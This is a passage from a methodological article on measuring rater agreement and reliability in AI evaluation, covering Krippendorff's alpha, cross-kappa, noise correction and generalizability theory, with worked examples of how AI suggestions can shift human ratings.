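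Fleiss's kappa also requires the same number of ratings for every output, so analysts usually discard outputs with missing ratings. When Zapf and colleagues randomly deleted half of the ratings in simulated data, Fleiss's kappa came out about 25% too low, while alpha was off by less than 1%. That result depends on the ratings being missing at random. If raters skip the outputs they find hardest, alpha will probably overstate how well they would have agreed on the full set.

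### What happens when raters share a suggestion

Now suppose the two raters judge the same ten answers while seeing an AI's suggested label for each. Both say yes to seven, both say no to two, and they disagree on one. The table compares these assisted labels with the unassisted ones, and with a version of the assisted labels in which every yes and no is swapped.

| | Both yes | Both no | Split | Share of labels that are yes | Alpha |
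|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 3 | 3 | 4 | 50% | 0.24 |
| Assisted | 7 | 2 | 1 | 75% | 0.75 |
| Assisted, every label reversed | 2 | 7 | 1 | 25% | 0.75 |

Agreement rose in the assisted condition because the raters' labels moved together, mostly towards yes. The direction did not contribute to the increase. Alpha would have been slightly higher, at 0.81, if the raters had agreed on yes for four items, agreed on no for five and split on one.

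Alpha can't detect a shift that all the raters share, because both kinds of disagreement in its formula depend only on differences among the ratings within one condition. The last row shows this most clearly. If an AI had persuaded both raters to reverse every label, all 20 labels would have changed, but alpha would have stayed at exactly 0.75. Similarly, adding a point to every score in either pair of raters above leaves alpha at 0.80.

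A shared suggestion also changes what alpha measures. Artstein and Poesio, summarizing Krippendorff's rules, say that raters' agreement shows that others could reproduce the labels only if the raters worked independently. Raters who discuss their answers break this rule. Raters who see the same AI suggestion may agree partly because of it, even if they never talk to each other. If two raters give the AI's label every time, and the AI uses more than one label, alpha will be 1 whether they copied the AI or were persuaded by good evidence it showed them.

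### Rare labels

Two raters check 100 answers for safety. They both label 94 "safe" and split on the other six. They agree 94% of the time, yet alpha is about −0.03. The pool contains 194 "safe" labels and six "unsafe" ones, so two labels drawn at random would differ 5.8% of the time. The raters differed on 6% of answers, which is slightly worse than chance.

Many statisticians regard this as a defect. Kilem Gwet attributed the same problem in Cohen's kappa to the way it estimates chance agreement, and proposed a coefficient called AC1 that uses a different estimate. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives chance agreement with two labels as 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of labels that are "unsafe". This never exceeds 0.5. In the example it is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.058, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.058)/(1 − 0.058), or about 0.94.

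Artstein and Poesio defend the low figure. Reliable raters can tell the categories apart, but when one label is very common, raters who can't tell them apart can still agree most of the time. If each rater had called a random 3% of answers unsafe without reading any of them, they would still have agreed on about 94%, and AC1 would still have been about 0.94. Reliability therefore depends on whether they agree on the rare label. If they had agreed that three answers were unsafe and 91 were safe, and had again split on six, raw agreement would still have been 94%, but alpha would have been 0.47.

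The defence seems right for safety checks, where the purpose is to find unsafe answers. But six "unsafe" labels are very little evidence, and an alpha near zero may only mean that the sample contained almost nothing unsafe. Krippendorff advises including enough examples of each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. If raters use a label 3% of the time, following this advice takes more than 5,500 outputs, so researchers would in practice need to add outputs they suspect are unsafe.

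Alpha can also be low when raters give similar scores, if all the scores fall in a narrow range. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two raters scored AI-written evidence and justifications for fact-checks of German claims from 0 to 10. On the coherence of the justifications, alpha was −0.043, although the raters' scores (averaged over three models) differed by only 0.46 points on average and were within one point of each other 92% of the time. Alpha was low because the raters agreed that nearly all the justifications were about equally coherent but disagreed on which were slightly better.

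### How high is high enough?

The usual thresholds come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook. Researchers may rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, but should discard anything lower. Artstein and Poesio point out that he first offered the lower figure very cautiously and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". The statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed a more generous scale, which counts anything above 0.60 as "substantial" agreement. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their divisions were arbitrary.

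Researchers don't apply either scale consistently. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language-processing papers report human annotation, describes its own raters' average alpha of 0.585 as decent, even though Krippendorff's rule calls for discarding data with an alpha that low.

A fixed threshold is hard to justify when the same ratings can give 0.20 or 0.81 depending on the distance function, and when 94% agreement can give −0.03 or 0.47. The right threshold also depends on the use. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) questioned the 0.80 rule for data used to train models. In their simulations, models could learn from very noisy labels if the disagreements were random, but had trouble with highly consistent labels if the remaining disagreements followed a pattern. This matters for AI-assisted ratings because an AI suggestion can reduce random disagreement while adding patterned errors.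 Artstein and Poesio reply that agreement was meant to show whether the labels capture something real, not to predict how well a model will learn.

### Intervals and the comparison of two alphas

An alpha from a small study is very uncertain. Statisticians usually measure the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw outputs at random from the study, with replacement, until they have as many as the study had, and they keep all of each output's ratings. They then recalculate alpha, repeat the process at least a thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

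Krippendorff's own procedure for computing confidence intervals resamples pairs of ratings and keeps expected disagreement fixed. When Zapf and colleagues tested it on simulated sets of 100 outputs, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time, while intervals from the standard method came close to 95%. Hughes found that even the standard method gives intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few outputs, and recommends a jackknife, which leaves out one output at a time. For Krippendorff's twelve-unit example, the customary interval runs from 0.459 to 1.000, and Hughes's from 0.228 to 0.951. Removing a single unit on which all four raters disagreed raises the customary estimate from 0.743 to 0.857.

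In the example with ten answers, the standard bootstrap gives an interval for alpha of roughly −0.4 to 0.8 for the unassisted raters and −0.1 to 1 for the assisted ones. Ten answers are far too few to establish that agreement rose, even though alpha increased from 0.24 to 0.75.

More answers would fix that problem, but even a precise difference between two alphas would not test whether judgments shifted. Alpha can stay the same while every label changes, as the reversed labels showed. It can rise without any systematic shift, for instance if the AI only makes raters more attentive and they make fewer slips. It can also fall when raters disagree less. Suppose two unassisted raters both call 80 answers safe and ten unsafe, and split on the other ten, which gives an alpha of 0.61. If an AI then persuades them that nearly everything is safe, they might agree on "safe" for 94 answers and split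 on only six, as in the earlier example, which would lower alpha to −0.03.

Comparing alphas makes sense when the question is about agreement itself. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds a language model to a pool of human raters and calculates alpha for the mixed group, to see whether the model agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. Statisticians have also developed formal tests of whether several groups agree equally well, including one for AC1 in *Homogeneity score test*. If the same outputs appear in both conditions, a bootstrap should resample the outputs, keeping each one's ratings from both conditions together, and recalculate the difference between the alphas each time. These methods test for a change in agreement, so detecting a shift in the ratings requires comparing the ratings themselves across conditions.

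### Reporting agreement in AI evaluation

James's guide, which covers both data labelling and the evaluation of model outputs, advises against relying on fixed cut-offs. It recommends that researchers report a confidence interval with every coefficient, describe how they assigned raters to outputs, and account for missing ratings and for how common each label is. It also recommends showing how spread out the labels are and where the disagreements fall, and documenting the raters' training and the interface they used. James warns that tight deadlines may inflate agreement by pushing raters towards superficial judgments. An AI suggestion could do the same by giving hurried raters an easy answer to accept.

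The advice about label frequencies is especially useful for studies of AI assistance. If a report gave only the two alphas, 0.24 and 0.75, the assisted raters would look better. Adding that their share of yes labels rose from 50% to 75% would alert readers to a possible shift. Even an unchanged share wouldn't rule out a shift, because opposite changes on different answers can cancel out. Others can check for this if researchers publish each rater's label for each output in both conditions.

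## Agreement between assisted and unassisted ratings

With every rater's label for every output in both conditions, researchers can measure how well unassisted raters agree with assisted ones. A suitable coefficient already exists for comparing two groups of people who have rated the same things. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, call it cross-kappa:

cross-kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

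The formula looks like the one for alpha, but every pair contains one unassisted and one assisted rating. An analyst calculates observed disagreement by comparing each unassisted rating with each assisted rating of the same output, and expected disagreement by comparing each unassisted rating with the assisted ratings of all outputs.

If two new raters gave assisted labels to the ten answers from the alpha example, each answer would have two unassisted and two assisted labels, which make four assisted-unassisted pairs.

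| Answers | Unassisted labels | Assisted labels | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Both yes | Both yes | 0 of 12 |
| 4 to 7 | Split | Both yes | 8 of 16 |
| 8 | Both no | Split | 2 of 4 |
| 9 and 10 | Both no | Both no | 0 of 8 |

Ten of the 40 pairs differ, so observed disagreement is 0.25. Half of the unassisted labels and three quarters of the assisted ones are yes, so a random pair differs with probability 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5. Cross-kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.50. Swapping every yes and no in the assisted condition leaves alpha within that condition at 0.75, but 30 of the 40 pairs then differ and cross-kappa falls to −0.50.

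### Allowing for noise within each condition

A cross-kappa of 0.50 is hard to interpret by itself. The unassisted raters barely agree with each other, so nobody should expect them to agree closely with the assisted raters, even if the AI changed nothing. Wong and colleagues therefore divide cross-kappa by the geometric mean of the two groups' internal reliabilities:

normalized value = cross-kappa / √(reliability of one group × reliability of the other)

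A normalized value near 1 means that the groups differ no more than their own raters do.

The division comes from the correction for attenuation, which the psychologist Charles Spearman devised more than a century ago. Random error in either of two measurements pulls the correlation between them towards zero, and dividing by the same geometric mean estimates what the correlation would be without that error. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) gives a recent example. For 24 counselling sessions, a single expert's rating correlated 0.57 with the average of four experts' ratings. Reliability was 0.53 for one expert and 0.82 for the average of four, and 0.57/√(0.53 × 0.82) is about 0.86. The paper concludes that both sets of ratings are noisy measurements of the same thing. That may be right, but with only 24 sessions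 the uncorrected correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the correction widens that range.

### Faces in three cities

Wong and colleagues tried their method on four million judgments of facial expressions by raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest. According to *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023), raters watched videos of faces, averaging about five seconds, and selected every emotion they saw from a list of 30.

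For "contentment", internal reliability was 0.45 in Mexico City and 0.64 in Kuala Lumpur. If raters in the two cities had applied the label to the same faces, cross-kappa should have been about 0.54, the geometric mean of those figures, but it was −0.03. Raters agreed fairly well within each city, but ratings from one city didn't help predict ratings from the other. Raters in the two cities may have understood the word differently or read the faces differently, and the coefficients don't distinguish these explanations. Assisted raters could likewise agree well with one another while applying a label to different outputs than unassisted raters do.

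The ratings of "awe" show the opposite danger, mistaking noise for a difference between groups. Cross-kappa between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, almost as low as for contentment. The normalized value was 0.69, which implies that the geometric mean of the two cities' internal reliabilities was only about 0.12. Raters hardly agreed about awe within their own cities, which explains most of the disagreement between the cities.

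Other researchers have since used cross-kappa to compare groups of raters, including in *GRASP* (2023), a framework for analyzing disagreement. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) uses the inverse ratio, dividing a group's internal reliability by its cross-kappa with another group. Values above 1 are supposed to mean that members agree more with one another than with outsiders, and values below 1 the reverse. The ratio is misleading when cross-kappa is near zero. For contentment in Mexico City, it would be 0.45/−0.03, or −15, which would wrongly indicate stronger agreement across groups than within them.

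Inel and colleagues' results illustrate how much agreement to expect when nothing changes. In one of their tasks, 15 people marked which organizations were relevant to short news videos, and the researchers repeated the task twice, at least three months apart each time. Individual raters disagreed a great deal, with an alpha between 0.25 and 0.30 in each round, and cross-kappa between rounds was very similar. But the share of raters who chose each organization was stable, correlating at 0.85 to 0.87 from one round to another. With alphas that low, the average of 15 raters should have a reliability of about 0.83 to 0.87, so the rounds agreed about as well as rater noise allowed.

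### A worked case with AI assistance

Using cross-kappa to compare assisted with unassisted ratings is an extension of the method, though it requires no new mathematics. For numerical scores, analysts can measure disagreement by the squared difference, as with interval alpha. Cross-kappa then takes the same form as the concordance correlation, which *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient* defines as:

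2 × covariance / (variance in one condition + variance in the other + squared difference between the averages)

Covariance here measures how much ratings of the same output vary together across the two conditions. Suppose ratings in each condition have a variance of 1, with 0.5 from differences between outputs and 0.5 from noise. Reliability is then 0.5 in each condition. If assistance has no effect, the covariance is also 0.5, so cross-kappa is 2 × 0.5/(1 + 1) = 0.50 and its normalized value is 1.

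If assistance instead adds 0.5 to every rating, the covariance stays the same but the denominator grows by 0.25. Cross-kappa falls to 1/2.25, or 0.44, and the normalized value falls to 0.89. If assistance does not change the average but reorders the outputs so that the covariance falls to 0.35, cross-kappa is 0.35 and the normalized value is 0.70. The table adds three possibilities. Its last column gives the ordinary correlation between the conditions, corrected for noise.

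| Effect of assistance | Cross-kappa | Normalized value | Noise-corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adds 0.5 to every rating | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Adds 1 to every rating | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Halves every rating's distance from the average | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Removes all noise from assisted ratings | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Reorders outputs | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

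Adding a full point to every rating and reordering the outputs give nearly the same normalized value. But only reordering changes which of two outputs a rater scores higher, and so would affect a reward model trained on those comparisons. Subtracting a point from every rating would give the same 0.67 as adding one, because the formula squares the difference between the averages. Even removing noise lowers the normalized value slightly, because the two conditions then have different variances.

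The noise-corrected correlation separates reordering from changes in the average and spread of ratings, so researchers should report it together with the difference in averages and the spread in each condition. It would also pick up opposite changes that cancel out in the averages. But researchers can't tell from it whether the order changed because raters learned new facts, deferred to the AI, interpreted the criterion differently or changed their values.

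### Comparing with experts, or with a pooled consensus

The published use closest to AI assistance involves new labelling tools. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023), a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, describes a study in which people judged whether advertisements broke Google's policies. One group of non-experts used the old tools and another used the new ones. Experts labelled the same advertisements to provide a reference.

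The people with the old tools agreed with one another even more than the experts did, but they seemed to flag too many advertisements. The people with the new tools agreed with one another considerably less, but their labels were closer to the experts', slightly for individual labels and much more clearly after normalization. Judging by internal agreement alone, Google would have concluded that the new tools made labelling worse. A study of AI assistance could copy this design by comparing the raters in each condition with experts who worked without the AI. That would show whether a shift brought raters closer to expert opinion, which comparing only the two conditions can't show.

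The post calculates these figures with a statistical model that gives each group its own average and estimates the noise-corrected correlation directly. It treats that correlation as roughly equivalent to normalized cross-kappa. The two are equal when the groups have the same average and spread, but they differ after a uniform shift, as in the table, where the correlation is 1.00 and normalized cross-kappa is 0.89.

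Studies of AI assistance have generally reported agreement within each condition rather than between conditions. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), pairs of raters agreed much more closely when an AI had marked possible errors. Cross-kappa would help show whether unassisted raters would have given the same scores. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also has a suitable design for cross-kappa, since people labelled the same texts without suggestions and with suggestions in several formats.

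Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, come closer to comparing the two conditions. Eighteen volunteers divided 30 videos into segments and labelled each segment as normal or abnormal. For every video, three volunteers started from an AI's proposed segments and three started from scratch. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the assisted volunteers agreed with one another at 0.67 and the unassisted volunteers at 0.62. The researchers then built a consensus from all six volunteers, and both groups matched it almost equally well, at 0.64 and 0.63. They conclude that the suggestions didn't distort people's judgment.

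That conclusion doesn't follow, because the assisted volunteers supplied half of the consensus. If all three had adopted the AI's segments while the other three agreed on different ones, both groups could match the combined result equally well despite a large difference between them. A better test would compare each assisted volunteer's segments directly with each unassisted volunteer's. If the suggestions had no systematic effect, those comparisons should average roughly 0.64, between the two within-group figures. A clearly lower average would indicate a shift. Gutiérrez and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could run this test.

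### Low reliability and repeated raters

Normalized values become erratic when raters within a condition hardly agree, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors. Even with four million judgments, Wong and colleagues got a normalized value of 2.15 for "shame", although no true correlation can exceed 1. The value in the example with ten answers is also too high, at 0.50/√(0.24 × 0.75), or about 1.18. In a small study with reliabilities as low as those for awe, an error of 0.03 in cross-kappa would move the normalized value from 0.69 to about 0.43 or 0.95.

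Psychologists have long had this trouble with Spearman's correction. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated tests of mental control whose true correlation was 0.80. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about one in ten was above 1. More elaborate models that estimate the noise and the correlation together, much like Google's, did not estimate the correlation precisely either, but they showed how uncertain the estimates were, so researchers were less likely to read meaning into chance results.

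Wong and colleagues use the bootstrap for confidence intervals, which the Google data scientists also prefer. Analysts should recalculate both reliabilities and cross-kappa in every resample, because all three are uncertain. However, resampling outputs doesn't solve the problem of having few raters. If each condition has three raters and one of the assisted raters is unusually strict, the whole assisted condition will look stricter, and adding outputs won't correct this. Random assignment makes this equally likely in either condition but doesn't prevent it.

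Having the same people rate in both conditions removes this problem, but it can make the errors in the two sets of ratings correlated. Spearman's formula assumes that the errors are uncorrelated, and *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* gives different corrections for when they aren't. A rater's particular reaction to an answer counts as noise within a condition because other raters don't share it, but if the reaction lasts, it makes that rater's scores in the two conditions more alike. This may have affected the counselling study, since the same four experts supplied both sets of ratings.

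The effect can hide a real shift. In the worked case, suppose lasting reactions of this kind account for 0.3 of the 0.5 noise variance, and the same two raters judge every output in both conditions. Half of the pairs across conditions then compare a rater with themselves, which adds 0.15 to the average covariance. If assistance reorders the outputs as before, the covariance rises from 0.35 to 0.50 and the normalized value rises from 0.70 to 1, the value expected if the AI had changed nothing. Analysts can avoid this by calculating cross-kappa only from pairs of different raters. They can then compare each rater's own unassisted and assisted scores separately, against the unassisted baseline.

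## Generalizability theory and the sources of variation

The size of that baseline depends on which parts of a rating stay the same between sessions. Agreement coefficients can't show this, but generalizability theory estimates each source of variation separately. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan wrote a textbook on it in 2001. Testing specialists use it most, often to find out whether a student would get the same essay score from another examiner or on another question.

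In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) defines a facet as a set of similar conditions of measurement. Raters are one facet and occasions are another. Outputs are what researchers want to measure, so they aren't a facet. In a crossed design, every rater judges every output on every occasion. In a nested design, some conditions occur only within others, as when each output has its own set of raters.

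Ratings from a crossed design with raters and occasions have seven variance components. The values below are invented, for a seven-point scale.

| Source | Variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.60 | Some outputs get higher ratings than others in general |
| Rater | 0.20 | Some raters are stricter than others |
| Output-rater | 0.30 | Some raters have a lasting liking or dislike for particular outputs |
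| Occasion | 0.02 | Everyone is more generous on some occasions |
| Rater-occasion | 0.03 | One rater is more generous on some occasions |
| Output-occasion | 0.05 | Everyone likes a particular output more on some occasions, for instance after news about its subject |
| Residual | 0.40 | Everything else, including slips |

The total is 1.60, so outputs account for only 38% of the variance. The components show where ratings vary but not why.

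### Estimating the components

Brennan calls a study that estimates these components a generalizability study. Analysts usually use analysis of variance, which measures how much the ratings differ along each source by calculating a mean square. Each mean square mixes several components, so analysts separate them by subtraction.

Suppose ten raters judge 50 outputs on two occasions. The residual mean square should be about 0.40. The output-rater mean square should be about 0.40 + 2 × 0.30, or 1.00, because each rater judges each output twice. Subtracting 0.40 from 1.00 and dividing by two recovers the component of 0.30. The output component takes more steps:

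output = (output mean square − output-rater − output-occasion + residual) / (raters × occasions)

With the expected mean squares, this is (13.50 − 1.00 − 0.90 + 0.40)/20, or 0.60. The formula adds the residual back because both subtracted mean squares contain it, so subtracting them removes it one time too many.

### Decision studies

A decision study uses the variance components to predict how reliable average ratings would be with other numbers of raters and occasions. Averaging over five raters divides every component that involves raters by five, and averaging over two occasions divides every component that involves occasions by two. The residual involves both, so it is divided by ten.

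The relative coefficient is the reliability of comparisons between outputs. Its error includes only the components that can change the order of outputs:

relative coefficient = output / (output + output-rater/R + output-occasion/O + residual/(R × O))

Here R is the number of raters and O is the number of occasions. For one rating, this is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.40), or 0.44. The absolute coefficient is for decisions that depend on the score itself, such as releasing only answers that average at least 5. Its denominator also includes rater/R, occasion/O and rater-occasion/(R × O), because a strict panel or a day when raters score generously can move an answer across the threshold.

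| Design | Ratings per output | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, once | 1 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Five raters, once | 5 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Five raters, twice | 10 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Ten raters, once | 10 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 100 raters, once | 100 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Asking five people twice is about as good as asking ten people once. The relative coefficient can't exceed 0.92 on a single occasion, however many people rate, because adding raters doesn't average out the output-occasion effect.

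The difference between the coefficients can matter a great deal. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had language models rate depression from interview transcripts. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were almost equally good at ranking people with depression above people without it. But at the standard threshold, one would flag 24 of every 100 people and the other 80.

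These predictions assume that the raters are random, meaning that they stand in for many others who might have done the job. If the same five people will always do it, they are a fixed facet, and their lasting reactions to outputs count as part of what the ratings measure. The coefficient for five raters on one occasion then rises from 0.76 to 0.84, but it applies only to those five. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) shows how large the effect of fixing a facet can be, in this case the writing task. For emails written by students of Chinese, the reliability of one human rater's score was 0.85 for the task at hand but 0.54 when the score was meant to apply to other tasks too.

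Nesting raters within outputs lowers the relative coefficient from 0.76 to 0.72. Each output then has its own five raters, so it may do badly only because they were strict.

### What a single session hides

Most rating studies have only one occasion. With the components in the example, such a study would give an estimate of 0.65 for the output component, which includes 0.05 from the output-occasion effect. The rater component would similarly come out at 0.23. The output-rater component and the residual would combine into a single figure of 0.70, and the relative coefficient for five raters would appear to be 0.82 when it is really 0.76.

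When a study includes only one condition of a facet, that facet's effects are mixed with those of other facets, which usually makes the measurement look more reliable than it is. Brennan (2017) calls this "the problem of one" in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*. Adding raters or outputs doesn't solve it. Repeating the study on another day and averaging the two coefficients doesn't either, because each study has the same flaw. Brennan suggests a supplementary study, possibly small, with at least two conditions of the missing facet. For example, a research team could ask some of its raters to judge some of the outputs again.

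The merged figure of 0.70 is a serious problem for a study of AI assistance. If it consists entirely of lasting reactions, it adds nothing to the difference between a rater's first and second ratings of an output, but if it is all momentary noise, it alone gives that difference a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Data from a single session fit both possibilities equally well, so they can't show how much raters would have changed their ratings without the AI.

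Repeated ratings reveal noise only if the source of that noise varies between them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes an extreme case, an AI judge that always gives the same score when it gets the same instructions. The paper points out that repeated scoring would make the judge's reliability 1.000, even if its scores changed whenever someone rephrased those instructions.

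### How much do ratings change without help?

When a rater judges the same output twice without help, only the components that can vary between occasions affect the difference between the two ratings. Both ratings contain these components, so the variance of the difference is twice the sum of their variances.

| Source | One rater, one output | Average of 10 raters and 50 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | 0.02 | 0.0200 |
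| Rater-occasion | 0.03 | 0.0030 |
| Output-occasion | 0.05 | 0.0010 |
| Residual | 0.40 | 0.0008 |
| Sum | 0.50 | 0.0248 |
| Variance of the difference | 1.00 | 0.0496 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.22 |

The difference between one rater's two ratings of the same output therefore has a standard deviation of 1.0. If these differences follow a bell curve, about one pair of ratings in 20 will differ by at least two points. The average over ten raters and 50 outputs has a standard deviation of only 0.22.

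The occasion effect is easy to miss because it contributes only 4% of the variance when one rater judges one output again, but it contributes 81% when researchers compare averages. Because all the raters share it, adding raters doesn't remove it. Even 1,000 raters would only reduce the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.21. Without the occasion effect, the standard deviation for the original ten raters would be 0.10. An analyst who overlooked the effect would therefore think a 0.3-point rise after the introduction of an AI assistant was three standard deviations above zero. The rise is actually about 1.3 standard deviations above zero, which could easily happen by chance.

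Raters may share an occasion effect because they all read the same news, received new guidelines or gained practice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest another possible cause in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. People who rate AI outputs under sustained stress, or after seeing a lot of distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If 20% of ratings came from people in this state, and it made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer, the overall rate would rise by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Adding more raters would not remove this shift.

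This is a hypothesis, and the percentages are only illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and that nobody has shown that strain affects preference ratings. Stress that lasted throughout a study would also bias the first and second ratings equally, so its effect would cancel out of the difference between them.

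They distinguish this bias from a second problem, that raters who share working conditions provide less independent information than their number suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. This correlation is also an assumption, because nobody has measured it directly among people who provide preference ratings for AI training. In the worked example, the correlation between two raters' average changes is 0.36. By the same formula, the ten raters provide as much information about change as about 2.4 independent raters, and adding more raters could not raise that figure above 2.8.

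A concurrent control solves this problem. Suppose a second group of ten raters judges the same 50 outputs on the same two days but never sees the AI's suggestions. Any effect of the day on all raters, or on all ratings of an output, appears in both groups and cancels when researchers subtract one group's change from the other's. If assistance has no effect, this difference has a standard deviation of 0.12, which would fall to 0.06 with 40 raters per group.

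The control group has to work under the same conditions as the assisted group, except for the assistance. If a company introduces an AI assistant and a higher daily quota together, a control group that keeps the old quota won't separate their effects. Scheduling raters on different days is a weaker alternative. It turns the effect of any particular day into individual noise that averages out, but it doesn't remove the effect of practice, which influences everyone's second ratings whenever they take place.

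### Assistance as a fixed condition

Assistance is a fixed condition because researchers want to compare only "assisted" and "unassisted" ratings, whereas the raters and occasions in a study are samples from many possible ones. Its main effect is therefore the difference between the two average ratings, not a variance component. Its interactions with raters and outputs do have variance components, which measure how much the effect of assistance varies across raters and across outputs.

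Suppose assistance raises ratings by 0.5 points on average, and its effect varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.4. About one rater in nine would then give lower ratings with the AI's help. This variation in the effect, called the assistance-rater interaction, could arise because some raters defer more to the AI, or because some know less about the subject and so learn more from its suggestions. It also makes the average effect less certain for raters outside the study. In the design with two groups of ten raters, it would increase the standard deviation of the estimated effect from 0.12 to 0.18. Adding raters would reduce that standard deviation, but adding outputs would not reduce the part that comes from differences between raters.

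The assistance-output interaction is the variation in the effect of assistance across outputs. If its standard deviation is 0.6, about a fifth of outputs get lower ratings with assistance despite the average rise, so the suggestions will change the order of some outputs. The effect would vary in this way if raters moved towards the AI's verdicts and the AI was more critical of some outputs than of others, or if the suggestions helped raters notice errors that only some outputs contained.

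A rater may also react to the suggestion for one output in a way that neither interaction predicts. If each rater judges each output once in each condition, this reaction looks the same as noise. Separating the two requires the same rater to rate the same output at least twice in each condition.

Finally, a study of one AI assistant can't establish the effect of AI assistance in general. Lin tested 11 open models with various wordings and answer formats. In an analysis of 330 of these combinations, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in depression scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%. The models had at most 21 billion parameters, so larger ones may agree more with each other. But if models' suggestions to raters differ by a similar amount, a study that shows raters only one model's suggestions has Brennan's problem of one. It can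 estimate the effect of that assistant, but another assistant might shift ratings in the opposite direction.

### Comparing people and AI models as raters

Researchers have used the theory more often to compare AI raters with human raters than to study human raters who have AI help. Song and colleagues had two trained examiners and seven AI models score 120 essays by 30 students. For two stories and two emails per student, they predicted a relative coefficient of 0.81 with two human raters and 0.71 with two AI raters.

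The variance components explain the gap. The AI models differed less in severity than the two examiners, but they were less consistent about which students did better. For story-writing, the residual variance was 0.311 for AI raters and 0.068 for human raters. The researchers also predicted that, for emails, one human and one AI rater together would be more reliable than one human and two AI raters, because the extra AI rater would reduce the weight of the human score.

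Results for AI raters vary by model. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (Gui, 2026) summarizes a 2024 comparison in which ChatGPT 3.5 was less reliable than four English teachers and ChatGPT 4 was more reliable. All of these models, including the ones Song and colleagues tested, are now old. Gui's own study used 24 versions of an automated essay scorer and found an absolute coefficient of 0.76 overall. In a separate analysis of individual essays, the coefficient fell from 0.88 for essays with the most predictable word choices to 0.84 for those with the least predictable. An overall figure can therefore overstate reliability for some kinds of output.

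Classroom ratings are much less reliable. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) analyzed scores that 63 trained raters gave to maths lessons in American schools. The relative coefficient for one rating of a teacher was 0.114. Language models trained on lesson transcripts were almost as reliable, at 0.106, while the coefficient for GPT models from a 2023 study was 0.007.

Hardy's results also show that agreement with human raters can be misleading. In ratings of how well teachers explained things, the trained models' scores correlated at 0.46 with those of a randomly chosen human rater, while human raters correlated with each other at only 0.27. Yet the models' relative coefficient for this criterion was 0.00, so their scores showed no stable differences between teachers. Hardy suspects that the models had learned speech patterns that accompany high scores but have little to do with good explanations.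 A decision study then predicted that ratings would become less reliable if a human observer added the GPT scores. With help from a group of the trained models, however, one administrator who observed two lessons could improve reliability as much as two administrators who each observed five. No administrator has tested these projections by working with the models.

In Lin's study, the absolute coefficient for a single combination of model, wording and format was 0.11. Averaging over 11 models, five wordings and three formats raised it only to between 0.53 and 0.55. No clinicians rated the same transcripts, so the study doesn't show whether people would have been more consistent.

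### How many raters and how many outputs?

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found that collecting ratings of more outputs didn't make up for a small panel in their own benchmark, though researchers often try this when comparing AI systems. Three fluent Bangla speakers judged how well emojis from eight AI systems captured the emotion in each of 290 sentences. The raters' average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35 on a five-point scale.

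Apart from the average differences between systems, raters' severity accounted for 29.1% of the variance, their reactions to particular sentences for 22.9%, and the residual for 32.6%. Raters also preferred different systems. One gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, while another didn't reward them. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as the only ones of interest, 19 of the 28 pairwise differences between systems were statistically significant, but none were when they treated the raters as a sample of possible raters. Removing one rater could move a system from third place to first or last.

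Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that three raters could never reach a reliability of 0.8 for comparing systems, no matter how many sentences they judged, because more sentences don't average out raters' tastes in systems. With 290 sentences, they estimate it would take 27 raters. The same reasoning applies to the assistance-rater interaction and affects the choice of significance test for assistance.

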